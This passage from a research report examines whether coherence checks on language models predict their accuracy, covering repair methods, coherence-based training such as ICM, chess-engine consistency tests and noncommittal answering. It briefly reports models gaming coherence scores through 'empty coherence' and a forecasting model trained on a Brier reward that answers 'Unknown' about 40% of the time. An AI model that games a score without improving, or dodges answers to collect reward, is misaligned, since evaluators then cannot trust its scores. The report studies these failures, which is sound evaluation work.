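By contrast, a model that lacks knowledge often fails the negation rule, which requires it to accept exactly one of a statement and its negation. If it has an independent 10% chance of accepting each, it obeys the rule only 18% of the time, well below the coin-tosser's 50%. Paleka and colleagues' forecasting checks showed a similar difference between rules that a model can satisfy without knowledge and rules that it can't.

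Wording habits may also contribute. Across the Gemma models, the average acceptability of the broader ending minus that of the more specific one fell from +0.17 in the smallest model to −0.24 in the largest. People probably write that a Golden Retriever is a dog more often than that it is a mammal, and a model that predicts text better should reflect this. Richardson and colleagues adjust for several acceptable endings competing for probability, but they warn against concluding that larger models reason worse overall.

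Their published scores also allow a comparison of the rules across all 12 models. Implication and transitivity correlate at 0.88, as one would expect, since a model that lacks the relevant knowledge can still satisfy both. Transitivity and negation correlate at −0.63, so models that scored higher on one tended to score lower on the other. The 12 models come from only three families, and the checks are sensitive to knowledge as well as logic, but the result is hard to reconcile with coherence being a single trait that any one check would reveal.

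### Where a single model contradicts itself

Gu and Chen divided their families into seven categories of 50, which shows where GPT-5.4 fails. For each category, the table gives the number of families in which GPT-5.4 got at least one of the five questions wrong. De Morgan's laws include the rule that "not both" means the same as "at least one is not".

| Category | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
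| Propositional logic | 7 | 0 |
| Syllogisms | 3 | 3 |
| De Morgan's laws | 0 | 0 |
| "All" and "some" | 4 | 40 |
| Multi-step inference | 0 | 0 |
| Nested negation | 25 | 3 |
| Conditional fallacies | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

GPT-5.4's total is 47 in both modes, but it fails on different kinds of questions. With reasoning off, more than half of the failures are on nested negations, such as whether it is not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals. With reasoning on, the model answers almost all of these correctly, but it answers "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions about "all" and "some", even though each has a definite answer. Knowing where the model fails in one mode would therefore mislead someone about where to trust it in the other.

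With reasoning off, the failures mostly don't fall where the model gets plainly worded questions wrong. GPT-5.4 got only four base questions wrong, and three of those were about "all" and "some", where it failed just four families. In nested negation it failed 25 families but got at most one base question wrong. Those failures evidently came from the wording rather than from errors about basic facts, such as that cats are mammals.

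With reasoning on, GPT-5.4's failed families and wrong base answers are concentrated in the same category. Questions about "all" and "some" account for 40 of the 47 failed families and 24 of the 25 wrong base answers. At least 35 of those 40 families contain real contradictions, with some answers right and others wrong, because a family could be coherently wrong only if the model answered "cannot be determined" to all five questions, and it gave that answer only five times for one of the five question types.

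A model's contradictions can predict its errors very well in one mode and poorly in another, depending on what causes the contradictions. Misreading a complicated sentence leads to contradictions but not to errors on simple questions, while being too cautious about a type of inference leads to both.

Difficulty is another possible link between inconsistency and error. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question at least 30 times and split their errors into two parts:

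error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is yes, and a model gives yes a probability of 90% in half its attempts and 50% in the other half. Its average is 70%, so the squared bias is 0.3² = 0.09. Every answer is 20 points from the average, so the variance is 0.2² = 0.04. The total error is 0.13, and variance makes up 31% of it.

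Hägele and colleagues call this share "error-incoherence", which is different from logical incoherence. A model that always gives a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain has an error-incoherence of zero because its answers don't vary, even though a bettor could exploit it. Error-incoherence also doesn't measure how many errors a model makes. A model that makes a random slip once in a thousand attempts and is otherwise right has an error-incoherence of almost 100%, because nearly all of its small error is variance.

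The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included graduate-level science questions, general knowledge and fixing software bugs. Variance made up a larger share of the models' errors on questions where they reasoned for longer, which also tended to be harder. Under the earlier model of slips and systematic errors, this suggests that slips account for more of the error on hard questions. If the same is true of logically linked questions, coherence checks should detect a larger share of a model's errors on hard questions than on easy ones.

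Even so, Hägele and colleagues found that variance's share of a model's error can differ greatly between groups of attempts with about the same accuracy. For each question, they split the model's attempts into those with longer reasoning than usual and those with shorter. Variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer attempts.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy general-knowledge questions, variance made up a smaller share of their remaining errors than it did for smaller models. On the hardest questions, its share stayed level or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. The results for easy questions fit Tan and colleagues' finding that larger models make far fewer varying errors but hardly fewer repeated ones. A large model's remaining errors on easy questions may therefore be the ones that consistency checks are most likely to miss.

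Valentin and colleagues tested more directly whether a model makes more errors on tasks where its own answers disagree. They found a clear link, though it was weaker than the link between disagreement and error when comparing different models. All the tasks were short Python programs, so the results can show which tasks to double-check within one subject, but not which subjects to distrust.

In people, coherence predicted accuracy on new questions better when the questions required the same skill than when they depended on separate facts. The same may be true of models. GPT-5.4's trouble with nested negation is a failure of skill, so it would probably also appear in a complicated sentence about drug interactions. But this trouble is weak evidence about whether the model knows which drugs are dangerous together.

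AI models vary more in general ability than people taking a rationality test do, so almost any sensible test separates the strongest models from the weakest, which isn't true of people. Among similar models, the correlations are weaker and the results look more like the human ones.

### Coherent parts, incoherent whole

Coherence within each of several subjects doesn't guarantee coherence on questions that connect them. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) studies this problem in systems that divide a question among several AI models. One such system had to forecast which sector would produce the largest US stock-market debut by an AI startup in 2026. It assigned one sector to each of four specialist models: infrastructure, model developers, applications and everything else. Each specialist gave a single probability, which can't contradict itself, but the four probabilities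 added up to 250% instead of 100%.

The distance from these forecasts to the nearest set that adds up to 100% is

(2.50 − 1) / √4 = 0.75

None of the specialists knew that the four sectors together covered every possibility, so none could have noticed the problem. Testing each specialist separately would not have revealed it either.

Kotawala proves that if a logical rule connects questions given to different parts of a system, each part's answers can be coherent while the combined answers break the rule. In an experiment with four language models and 1,876 sets of linked questions, Kotawala first made each model's own answers coherent, then assigned questions in the same set to different models. The combined forecasts were incoherent in 33% to 94% of cases. The violations were worst when the questions divided up all the possible outcomes, as the four sectors do.

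The theorem also applies to one model that answers questions on different subjects in separate conversations. Its forecasts about an election and its forecasts about interest rates could each be coherent, yet it might give a 70% chance that a candidate wins, a 60% chance that rates fall, and a 20% chance that both happen. Given the first two figures, the chance of both must be at least 30%. Only a check that combines the two subjects can find this contradiction.

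If every model answers every question, the average of their coherent forecasts is coherent too, but with four models this takes four times as many answers. Kotawala also tried giving the specialists retrieved documents, telling them how the outcomes fit together, and asking another model to combine their answers. Each either failed to help or made things worse. Adjusting the combined probabilities mathematically does remove the incoherence, if someone has listed the rules that connect them.

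## Whether making a model more coherent makes it more accurate

Revising a set of answers to make them coherent tends to improve them slightly when a well-informed reviewer chooses the changes, but not reliably when a fixed rule chooses them. Training can make a model far more coherent with no clear gain in accuracy, and some training runs have produced models whose answers are consistent with each other but no longer match the facts. The most successful training method works mainly by drawing out information the model already contains, and logical consistency is secondary.

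Correlations between models can't show whether coherence is only a by-product of ability. A more direct test is to make one model more coherent and change nothing else, so that any change in its accuracy must come from the intervention. All three views predict that replacing a model's incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent set will improve its accuracy somewhat, because the dominance theorem guarantees that this set has a lower total error. The general view also predicts that training for coherence will help on rules and subjects that the training didn't cover.

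### Repair by a fixed rule

Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, a program that wraps around an ordinary forecasting model. It answers a question in three steps:

1. It generates logically related questions, such as the negation of the original.
2. It asks the model each question separately.
3. It finds the coherent probabilities that would earn a bettor the largest guaranteed profit against the model's answers, and returns the one for the original question.

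For a negation pair, the last step is a kind of averaging. If the model gives an event 70% and its negation 50%, the negation implies a probability of 50% for the event, so the program returns about 60%.

ArbitrageForecaster's own answers can still be incoherent. Suppose the model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it, and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program averages the first two figures to answer the original question, returning about 55%, and the last two to answer the paraphrase, returning about 65%. Applying the program to its own output narrows such gaps, but the cost grows quickly. Paleka and colleagues estimate that four rounds with all ten rules would cost about $2,500 per question, even with the cheap model GPT-4o-mini, so they tried only three rules. The table shows the average violations and Brier scores on news questions after four rounds, and lower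 is better for both. "Weighted average" is the rule that P(A) must be the weighted average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B).

| | No repair | Negation | Paraphrase | Negation and paraphrase | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation violations | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase violations | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Weighted-average violations | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
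| Conditional probability violations | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| All ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Each repair cut violations of its own rule by at least half. The effects on other rules were mixed. Repairing negation more than doubled violations of the conditional probability rule and made the forecasts less accurate. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the program doesn't reliably improve accuracy or coherence on other checks.

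The last column is more encouraging than the table as a whole. Repair with the weighted-average rule lowered the average violation on all ten checks and improved the Brier score by 0.012. Paleka and colleagues had expected this rule to help most because it makes the forecast of A depend on a related question B, which brings in new information. They don't regard these results as clear evidence for that, and they tested only one small model, but the idea seems worth a larger trial.

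The dominance theorem guarantees that a repair lowers the total error on all the linked questions, but the Brier scores in the table count only the original questions, so a repair can still make them worse. Suppose a model gives 80% to an event that then happens, and 50% to its negation. The squared errors are 0.04 and 0.25, totaling 0.29. The nearest coherent pair is 65% and 35%, which lowers the total to about 0.25 but triples the error on the original question, from 0.04 to 0.12.

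This is probably what happened to GPT-4o-mini. One round of negation repair worsened its Brier score from 0.185 to 0.204. An average of two forecasts can't have a worse Brier score than the average of their two scores, so the forecasts implied by the negated questions must have scored about 0.223 or worse. This figure is approximate because ArbitrageForecaster doesn't take a plain average. The model was apparently much worse at forecasting when the question was negated, and the repair mixed those forecasts with the better, direct ones.

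Dragonevskiy found the opposite pattern when applying a similar repair to Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers about real facts. Reconciling statements with their negations raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2%. Forcing answers to agree across different phrasings lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 46.8%, though a drop this small could be chance. A contradiction doesn't show which answer is better, so a rule that always takes the midpoint between the two will help some models and harm others.

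### Repair by an informed reviewer

The review that FutureSearch used to measure its agents' consistency also repairs inconsistencies in their forecasts. It goes through the questions in date order so that no forecast can use information that became available later.

The reviewed forecasts had better Brier scores than the originals for all nine agents. Four of the gains were statistically significant: 0.0031 for the agent built on Claude Sonnet 5, 0.0027 and 0.0017 for two built on GPT-5.5, and 0.0026 for one built on GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five, between 0.0003 and 0.0014, could be due to chance. The gains are small, but 0.003 is about the difference in score between the second and fourth best agents.

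According to FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast*, the review costs a few dollars for a set of forecasts whose research costs a few thousand. Most questions have no related ones to compare them with, so the review doesn't change their forecasts. The forecasts it did change improved by 0.0048 on average.

Agents whose forecasts needed the largest changes tended to gain the most accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. The most consistent agent, built on Claude Opus 5, gained only 0.0003. One would expect this pattern if incoherence is a source of error that a review can remove. But a reviewer that knew more than the weaker agents would produce the same pattern, since it would change their forecasts more and improve them more.

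The reviewer has at least two advantages over ArbitrageForecaster. It can judge which number is wrong, and it can correct implausible numbers even when they break no law of probability. FutureSearch's hypothetical example about Russia gives a 7% chance of an invasion of Austria and an 8% chance of an invasion of any European country other than Ukraine. A sensible reviewer would greatly lower the first figure and slightly raise the second. ArbitrageForecaster would change neither, because the two are logically consistent.

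The reviewer also has better information. ArbitrageForecaster generates related questions and gets a quick answer to each from the same model. FutureSearch's agents spend several minutes researching every question, so one forecast may reflect facts that the agent missed when making another. ArbitrageForecaster's base model, GPT-4o-mini, is also far weaker than any of FutureSearch's agents. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

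Neither method changes the underlying model. Repairing a model's election forecasts therefore can't improve its answers about drug interactions, unless someone repairs those too.

### How much repair helped intelligence analysts

A study of human judgments separates the effect of repair from that of averaging. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave 50 British intelligence analysts a fictional case in which a detained man belonged to one of four tribes. The analysts knew the size of each tribe and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each. From this information, the researchers calculated the correct probabilities for the four tribes as 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

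Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 154% in one group and 177% in another, which had just learned a standard technique for comparing hypotheses. The repair moved each analyst's answers to the nearest set that added up to 100%, which usually means subtracting the same amount from all four. For example, answers of 30%, 40%, 50% and 40% become 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%.

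The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the analysts' probabilities and the correct ones. It also shows the results of Mandel and colleagues' repair of random numbers.

| | Analysts | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 23 | 33 |
| After repair | 15 | 21 |
| After repair and averaging all 50 analysts | 9 | |

Repair and averaging together reduced the analysts' error by 61%, or 14 points. Repair accounts for eight of these points and averaging for six.

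However, repair reduced the error of random numbers by about the same proportion. It lowered the analysts' probabilities, which tended to be too high, but it didn't improve their ranking of the tribes, because subtracting the same amount from four numbers leaves their order unchanged. Someone who knew nothing and answered 25% for every tribe would have been off by 13.5 points on average, about the same as a typical analyst after repair.

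The averages did reflect the analysts' knowledge. Their final error of nine points was well below 13.5, and larger groups ranked the tribes more accurately, while averaging random numbers didn't improve the ranking. Giving more weight to coherent analysts was slightly less accurate than a simple average, although it had helped in the earlier experiments with students.

### Training a model on labels that fit together

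Developers can try to change the model itself instead of correcting its answers one set at a time. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which trains a model on its own answers without labels showing which are right.

ICM starts with a model that has learned to predict text but has had no further training as a chatbot, and with a large set of unlabelled claims. It searches for a set of "true" and "false" labels with a high score, where

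score = *α* × (how well the model can predict each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions)

and *α* sets the balance between the two parts. The search runs as follows:

1. ICM gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim and chooses the label that the model finds most likely, given the labels so far.
3. If the new label contradicts an earlier one, it tries the consistent combinations and keeps the one with the best score.
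4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. Early in the search, it sometimes accepts a lower score to avoid getting stuck.
5. After many repetitions, it trains the model on the resulting labels.

An example from Wen and colleagues shows why the score needs both parts. One claim is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and another is that honesty is more harmless than lying. One must be labeled "true" and the other "false", but logic alone doesn't determine which. A similar pair of claims compares hacking the tests for a program with writing correct code. Labeling honesty and correct code as more harmless is consistent, and so is swapping all four labels, but the swapped labels are harder to predict for a model that has learned what "harmless" means.

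The next table shows percentage accuracy on new questions from the same task after training on three kinds of labels. The reference labels were correct answers, except in the task about chatbot replies, where ordinary human annotators provided them.

| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
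| Is this claim true or a common misconception? | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Which of two chatbot replies is better? | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

ICM came within about one point of training on correct answers and did better than training on the annotators' labels. On the blog posts, people were right only about 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to help train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet as an assistant. On average, it did as well as a version trained with Anthropic's own human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding.

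The result for misconceptions is the most surprising, because the questions come from TruthfulQA, the test on which Raj and colleagues found almost no correlation between consistency under rewording and accuracy. The models' training text may have included this public test. Wen and colleagues can't rule that out, but they give evidence that it doesn't explain their results.

But ICM is only partly a test of coherence as this report defines it. Removing the penalty for contradictions made the results for misconceptions only moderately worse. The penalty was essential for chatbot replies, because without it the search almost always gave every claim the same label. Wen and colleagues conclude that the method works mainly because of predictability, and that the logical rules mostly prevent this kind of failure. An older method by Burns and colleagues, which relies only on simple logical consistency,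 was much less accurate.

ICM also can't teach a model a new concept. Wen and colleagues tested it on an invented rule that the better of two poems is always the one that mentions the sun. ICM's labels were no better than chance, because the model had not learned to associate mentioning the sun with quality.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory that explains both the success and the failure. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the probability that a model would give all of them, predicting each from those before it:

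coherence = log P(answer 1) + log P(answer 2 given answer 1) + log P(answer 3 given answers 1 and 2) + …

Answers that follow from a few general principles score higher than unrelated answers. Qiu and colleagues prove that when such a score guides learning, they can guarantee the highest accuracy if the model's initial expectations are as close as possible to the process that generates the right answers. A model trained on a large amount of text is usually the best available approximation of that process. They caution that this guarantee is for bad cases and doesn't prove that the method is the best in practice.

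If the theory is right, the accuracy gained from this kind of training comes from the text the model was already trained on. The training should work well on subjects the text covers accurately and poorly on subjects where the text is thin or mistaken. This prediction fits the local view better than the idea that coherence itself produces accuracy.

### Training against contradictions directly

Other researchers propose training models to obey explicit rules. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) suggests generating many artificial questions with known logical links, asking a model for its probabilities, and using the profit that arbitrage could make from those probabilities as a penalty. This method requires no answer key. Andrews proposes similar penalties for incoherent choices, but reports no experiments and says the method should supplement other training, because a perfectly coherent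 model could have arbitrary beliefs.

Andrews places the proposal within a broader programme set out by Pres and colleagues in 2026. According to Andrews, they argue that much of what developers want from a language model is consistency between its responses to related inputs. Developers could therefore train for consistency directly, either by strictly requiring it or by penalising violations.

Dragonevskiy has tested a version of this idea on small models. In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained to answer yes-or-no questions about real facts. In half of the runs, training also penalized the model whenever a bettor could profit from its answers to a statement and its negation, or to the same statement in two formats. The penalty nearly eliminated contradictions between the model's answers to statements and their negations, but average accuracy on new facts was 78.9% with the penalty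 and 86.2% without it.

The average combines very different outcomes. Of the four runs with the penalty, one kept its accuracy. Two others collapsed into empty coherence, and their answers to questions that required a chain of inferences were no better than guessing. Dragonevskiy found that a collapsed model can either answer 50% to everything or give extreme answers that agree with each other but are unrelated to the truth. Both patterns satisfy the rules, so the penalty doesn't push a model out of either one.

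Dragonevskiy then added what the paper calls an anchor, a further penalty for squared errors on statements whose truth is known. The table compares ten runs trained only on facts with ten that added both the earlier penalty and the anchor. The negation violation is half the difference between 100% and the sum of the probabilities given to a statement and its negation, so 0.237 means the sum is typically off by 47 percentage points.

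| | Before training | Facts only | Facts, penalty and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation violations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Profit from differences between formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Transitivity violations (no training on this rule) | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts, % | 55.3 | 83.2 | 84.8 |
| Accuracy on chains of inferences, % | 73.0 | 94.0 | 91.4 |

With the anchor, only one run in ten clearly collapsed. Negation violations fell by a factor of almost 200, but accuracy on new facts was only 1.6 points higher than without the penalty, which is less than the usual difference between two runs. In a repeat with Phi-3.5, another small model, the gap was larger, with accuracy at 82.2% with the penalty and 77.6% without it.

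In this experiment, large changes in coherence had little effect on accuracy. Training on facts alone (the middle column) raised accuracy by 28 points but made the model slightly less coherent. That result may not hold for better models. Andrews reports a 2025 finding by Chandak and colleagues that training a model to forecast real events also made it more coherent on Paleka and colleagues' checks, although coherence wasn't a goal of the training.

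### Preventing empty coherence

The anchor is the best-tested remedy so far, but it requires some questions with known answers, and part of the appeal of using coherence is not needing them. The anchor also has to be adjusted for each model. With the same settings, one of four runs with the larger Qwen2.5-7B collapsed. Four further runs with either a weaker penalty or a stronger anchor did not.

Another approach is to make the checks harder to pass without knowledge. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on a consistency score could learn to raise the score without forecasting any better. They suggest drawing checks at random from many kinds, or having an opponent invent checks that the model is likely to fail. Including the conditional probability rule would catch a model that answers 50% to everything, but not one that answers with complete certainty.

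Dragonevskiy tried such an opponent, a small network that chose bets against the model from a mix of real and false contradictions without being told which were which. It learned to place 75% of its money on the real contradictions, up from about half, and made the model about as coherent as the exact calculation had. But accuracy on chains of inferences fell to 73.5%, so the opponent did not solve the problem of stability.

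Stopping early also seems to help. Qiu and colleagues saw models collapse into a narrow range of answers when pushed too hard for coherence. Applying moderate pressure and ending the process sooner limited the collapse.

### Whether the effects of training reach other subjects

Some of the gains in coherence spread beyond the training questions. Dragonevskiy's penalty never covered transitivity, but violations of that rule fell in all ten runs. The gains also held when the wording changed. Phi-3.5 was trained on negations that began "it is not the case that". When the test used "it is false that" instead, its violations were 0.005, compared with 0.126 for the version trained without the penalty.

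This is still much narrower than transfer between elections and drug interactions, because the test statements came from the same templates as the training statements and concerned the same relations, such as which of two mountains is higher. Dragonevskiy concludes that the improvement in transitivity depended on the vocabulary used in training rather than the type of rule, which is closer to what the local view predicts. ICM's main results don't test transfer either, because Wen and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same task.

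The closest thing to a positive result comes from a different research group, also led by someone named Qiu. According to Andrews's summary, in 2026 the group trained language models to imitate a program that updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, and the improvement carried over to new tasks. Applying Bayes' rule is a general skill, so this agrees with the finding in humans that coherence is most informative when the same reasoning produces both sets of answers. But the program also gave the models examples of good answers, so the gain may not come from coherence alone.

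A direct test would be to train a model to be coherent about elections only and then measure its accuracy on drug interactions. It would need a comparison model with the same amount of ordinary training on elections, because extra practice with probabilities might help by itself. None of the experiments described here ran such a test.

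## What coherence can tell us where answers cannot be checked

When questions have no answer key, like those Fluri and colleagues chose, failing a coherence check proves that a model is wrong somewhere and is fairly good evidence that it is unreliable. Passing is much weaker evidence that it is reliable, and passing on a different subject may be no evidence at all. Coherence is therefore more useful for ranking models and ruling some out than for certifying any of them.

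### From chess to forecasts for 2028

Anyone can see who wins a chess game, but no human is strong enough to check a top engine's judgment of a single position. Leela Chess Zero rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Fluri and colleagues rotated and mirrored 200,000 random positions without pawns, which should not change the rating. It moved by more than 0.05 in 20% of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but after that move was played, it put Black's chance at zero.

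Letting the chess engine Leela search eight times as many positions before answering made failures three to six times rarer. But a program that looked for positions where Leela would contradict itself found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did, so a low failure rate on random questions can be misleading.

The chess results also show that catching a system in a contradiction is little evidence that an alternative would be more reliable. Leela plays far better than any person despite its blunders, so a player who caught it in a contradiction and followed their own judgment instead would usually do worse.

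Fluri and colleagues asked two OpenAI models from 2023 to forecast events up to 2050. The table shows the percentage of checks with a strong violation, meaning more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For negation, a violation is strong if the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to less than 80% or more than 120%. The "successive years" check asked, for example, for the 100-metre world record in 2025, 2028 and later years, because a record can't get slower over time. In the last row, the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer both together.

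| | Negation | Paraphrase | Successive years | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.6 | 30.8 | 42.0 | 68.6 |
| GPT-4 | 10.9 | 12.5 | 16.0 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4, told to consider the opposite | 2.9 | 17.3 | not tested | 68.6 |

These failure rates are now mainly of historical interest, but two patterns still matter. GPT-4 improved much less on the most complex rule than on the simple ones, and the instruction that nearly eliminated negation failures didn't help with the other rules.

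The bail test used the records of 1,560 real suspects. Nobody can learn whether a jailed suspect would have reoffended, so the decisions can't all be checked. But whatever the right decision is, a longer criminal record shouldn't make bail more likely. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo altered versions of each record, and in 78 cases (5%) it denied bail to the original suspect but granted it to one with a worse record. They suggest that the model was more consistent here than in forecasting because each case had only a few facts, which made a simple rule easy to apply. Such a rule could still be bad, since a judge who denied bail to everybody would pass the test perfectly.

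In a second legal test, a smaller model predicted whether cases involved human rights violations. Rewording a random fact rarely changed the prediction, but when the researchers reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped. These flips matter even if contested cases have no right answers, because courts are supposed to treat like cases alike.

None of these tests compared coherence with accuracy, as Paleka and colleagues later did. They also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, failed 66% of the conditional probability checks and 49% of the negation checks, but only 7% of the consequence checks. Paleka and colleagues call these scores the best available proxy for long-term forecasting ability, with many caveats. They ran only one model on these checks, so we can't yet use the scores to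 rank models.

Andrews also points out that a check no longer has to select particular rules to test. The search for the most profitable combination of bets covers everything that the laws of probability require of a given set of answers. If a model passes, no further test of the same answers can show that they are incoherent, though asking a new question might reveal incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar ran this check on stock forecasts up to ten years ahead, but nobody will know for years whether the more coherent forecasts were more accurate.

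### How much a pass or a failure is worth

Suppose half of all models are reliable on the subject a user cares about, and that reliable models pass a certain check on that subject 90% of the time, while unreliable ones pass it 60% of the time. Out of 100 reliable and 100 unreliable models, 150 would pass, 90 of them reliable, and 50 would fail, 10 of them reliable. A pass therefore raises the probability that a model is reliable from 50% to 60%, and a failure lowers it to 20%.

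The table repeats this calculation for other invented cases. All figures are percentages.

| Check | Reliable models that pass | Unreliable models that pass | Chance of reliability after a pass | Chance of reliability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the target subject | 90 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| On another subject, if coherence is general | 90 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| On another subject, if coherence is local | 75 | 75 | 50 | 50 |
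| On another subject, if either view is equally likely | 82.5 | 67.5 | 55 | 35 |
| On the target subject, after training on the checks | 98 | 95 | 51 | 29 |
| A harder check on the target subject | 60 | 15 | 80 | 32 |

If coherence is local, a model's reliability on the target subject doesn't affect whether it passes a check on another subject, so the user learns nothing about the target subject from the result. If developers have trained their models on the checks, nearly all models pass, so a pass is almost uninformative. A failure is still informative, but rare. A pass is most informative when unreliable models seldom pass, as in the last row.

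The probability that a model is reliable after it passes a check also depends on how common reliable models are. On problems beyond human experts, they may be rare. If only 10% of models are reliable, passing the first check in the table raises a model's probability of being reliable from 10% to just 14%.

Under the by-product view, the value of a check depends on what the user already knows. Suppose half of all models are strong and half are weak. Of the strong models, 80% are reliable on the target subject, and all pass the check. Of the weak ones, 20% are reliable, and half pass regardless of reliability. Overall, 90% of reliable models and 60% of unreliable ones pass, as before, and a pass again implies a 60% chance of reliability. But a user who already knows from an ordinary benchmark that a model is strong should put the chance at 80% before running the check, and a pass doesn't change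 that.

Several passes are stronger evidence of reliability than one if the checks are different enough. Each pass in the first row multiplies the odds of reliability by 1.5 (90% divided by 60%), so five independent passes would raise the probability from 50% to 88%. But if all five are negation checks, and a model passes them because it has learned to make such pairs add up to 100%, they are little more evidence than a single pass.

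A user who wants to know where to trust a particular model needs to know how often it passes coherence checks on subjects where it is reliable and on subjects where it isn't. Comparisons between models don't provide these rates. A model can also fail many checks where it makes few other errors, as GPT-5.4's trouble with nested negation showed.

### Designing the checks

Coherence in one subject can be a poor guide to coherence in another, so it is safest to test the target subject itself. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budget choices in 2023 and found an average consistency above 0.997, where 1 is perfect. Dutch adults averaged 0.88 on similar choices in an earlier study. Yet GPT-3.5-turbo strongly violated the negation rule on more than half of Fluri and colleagues' forecasting pairs. The budget test was fairly easy, with only two goods and a limited number of budgets,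 but an evaluator who relied on it would have badly overestimated how coherent the model's forecasts were.

Andrews also recommends giving the model the same role throughout a batch of questions. It isn't clear that a model should give the same probabilities when it answers as a cautious insurer and as an enthusiastic investor, so a disagreement between the two may not be an error. For a practical test, the natural choice is the role the model will have in use.

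The test questions should be as hard as the real ones. Slips seem to make up a larger share of a model's errors on hard questions, so results from easy ones may not apply. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem with models' stated confidence, which is too high on hard tasks and too low on the easiest. The logical rules should also be demanding. If Fluri and colleagues had tested GPT-4 only on negation and paraphrase, they would have found strong violations in about one case in nine and missed its much worse performance on Bayes' rule.

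Using several kinds of coherence check makes it harder for a model to pass by learning a trick. An evaluator should also keep some of the checks secret, as Paleka and colleagues suggest for future versions of their benchmark of questions that resolve in 2028. A developer can train a model to give consistent answers to published pairs of questions, even though it can't train the model on the outcomes of events that haven't happened.

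The logical links have to be sound, or the check will raise false alarms. Fluri and colleagues used GPT-4 to write paraphrases and then checked them by hand, but they acknowledge that some pairs may still describe slightly different events. Evaluators should therefore prefer rules that need no expertise to verify when the subject is beyond human expertise. One such rule is that rotating a chess position without pawns doesn't change who is winning.

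Forecasts that influence events are a harder problem. If a government acts on a forecast of a food shortage, the shortage may not happen, so the right probability depends on the model's forecast. Fluri and colleagues note that such cases can have several self-consistent forecasts, and their checks don't allow for this.

### Consistency by committing to nothing

A model can also avoid contradicting itself by not committing to an answer. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, gave small open models 204 sets of premises. For each set, they asked whether a conclusion followed and, separately, whether its opposite followed. Answering yes to both is a contradiction, but answering no to both is allowed, because the premises may not settle the matter. The premises did settle it in 142 of the 204 cases.

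Mohammad and Hasan added up the probabilities that a model gave to the two "yes" answers:

violation = the amount by which the total exceeds 1, or zero if it doesn't

A model that gives both sides a probability of 5% has a total of 0.1 and no violation, but its answers aren't useful. Mohammad and Hasan therefore also counted definite answers, in which a model gave one side a probability of at least 60% and the other a probability at least 10 percentage points lower. The last row of the table is a hypothetical model that always answers no to both questions.

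| | Average violation | Definite answers, % | Definite answers that were right, % | Right overall, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.025 | 7.4 | 80.0 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.166 | 30.9 | 50.8 | 40.2 |
| Phi-2 | 0.195 | 41.7 | 56.5 | 44.1 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.698 | 79.4 | 34.6 | 34.3 |
| Always no | 0 | 0 | none given | 30.4 |

Qwen2.5-3B was by far the most coherent model but only the third most accurate. It gave 15 definite answers, 12 of them right, and left questions undecided almost as often when the premises settled them as when they didn't. It was much more coherent than the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B but slightly less accurate overall. Someone who looked only at contradictions would have mistaken its shortage of definite answers for an improvement in logic.

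These models are tiny by current standards, but training can make larger ones noncommittal too. Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer open questions about the news and state its confidence (*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, 2025). When they rewarded it only with a version of the Brier score, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, because a low-confidence guess received very little reward even if it was right. Adding a reward for correct answers cut this to about 4%.

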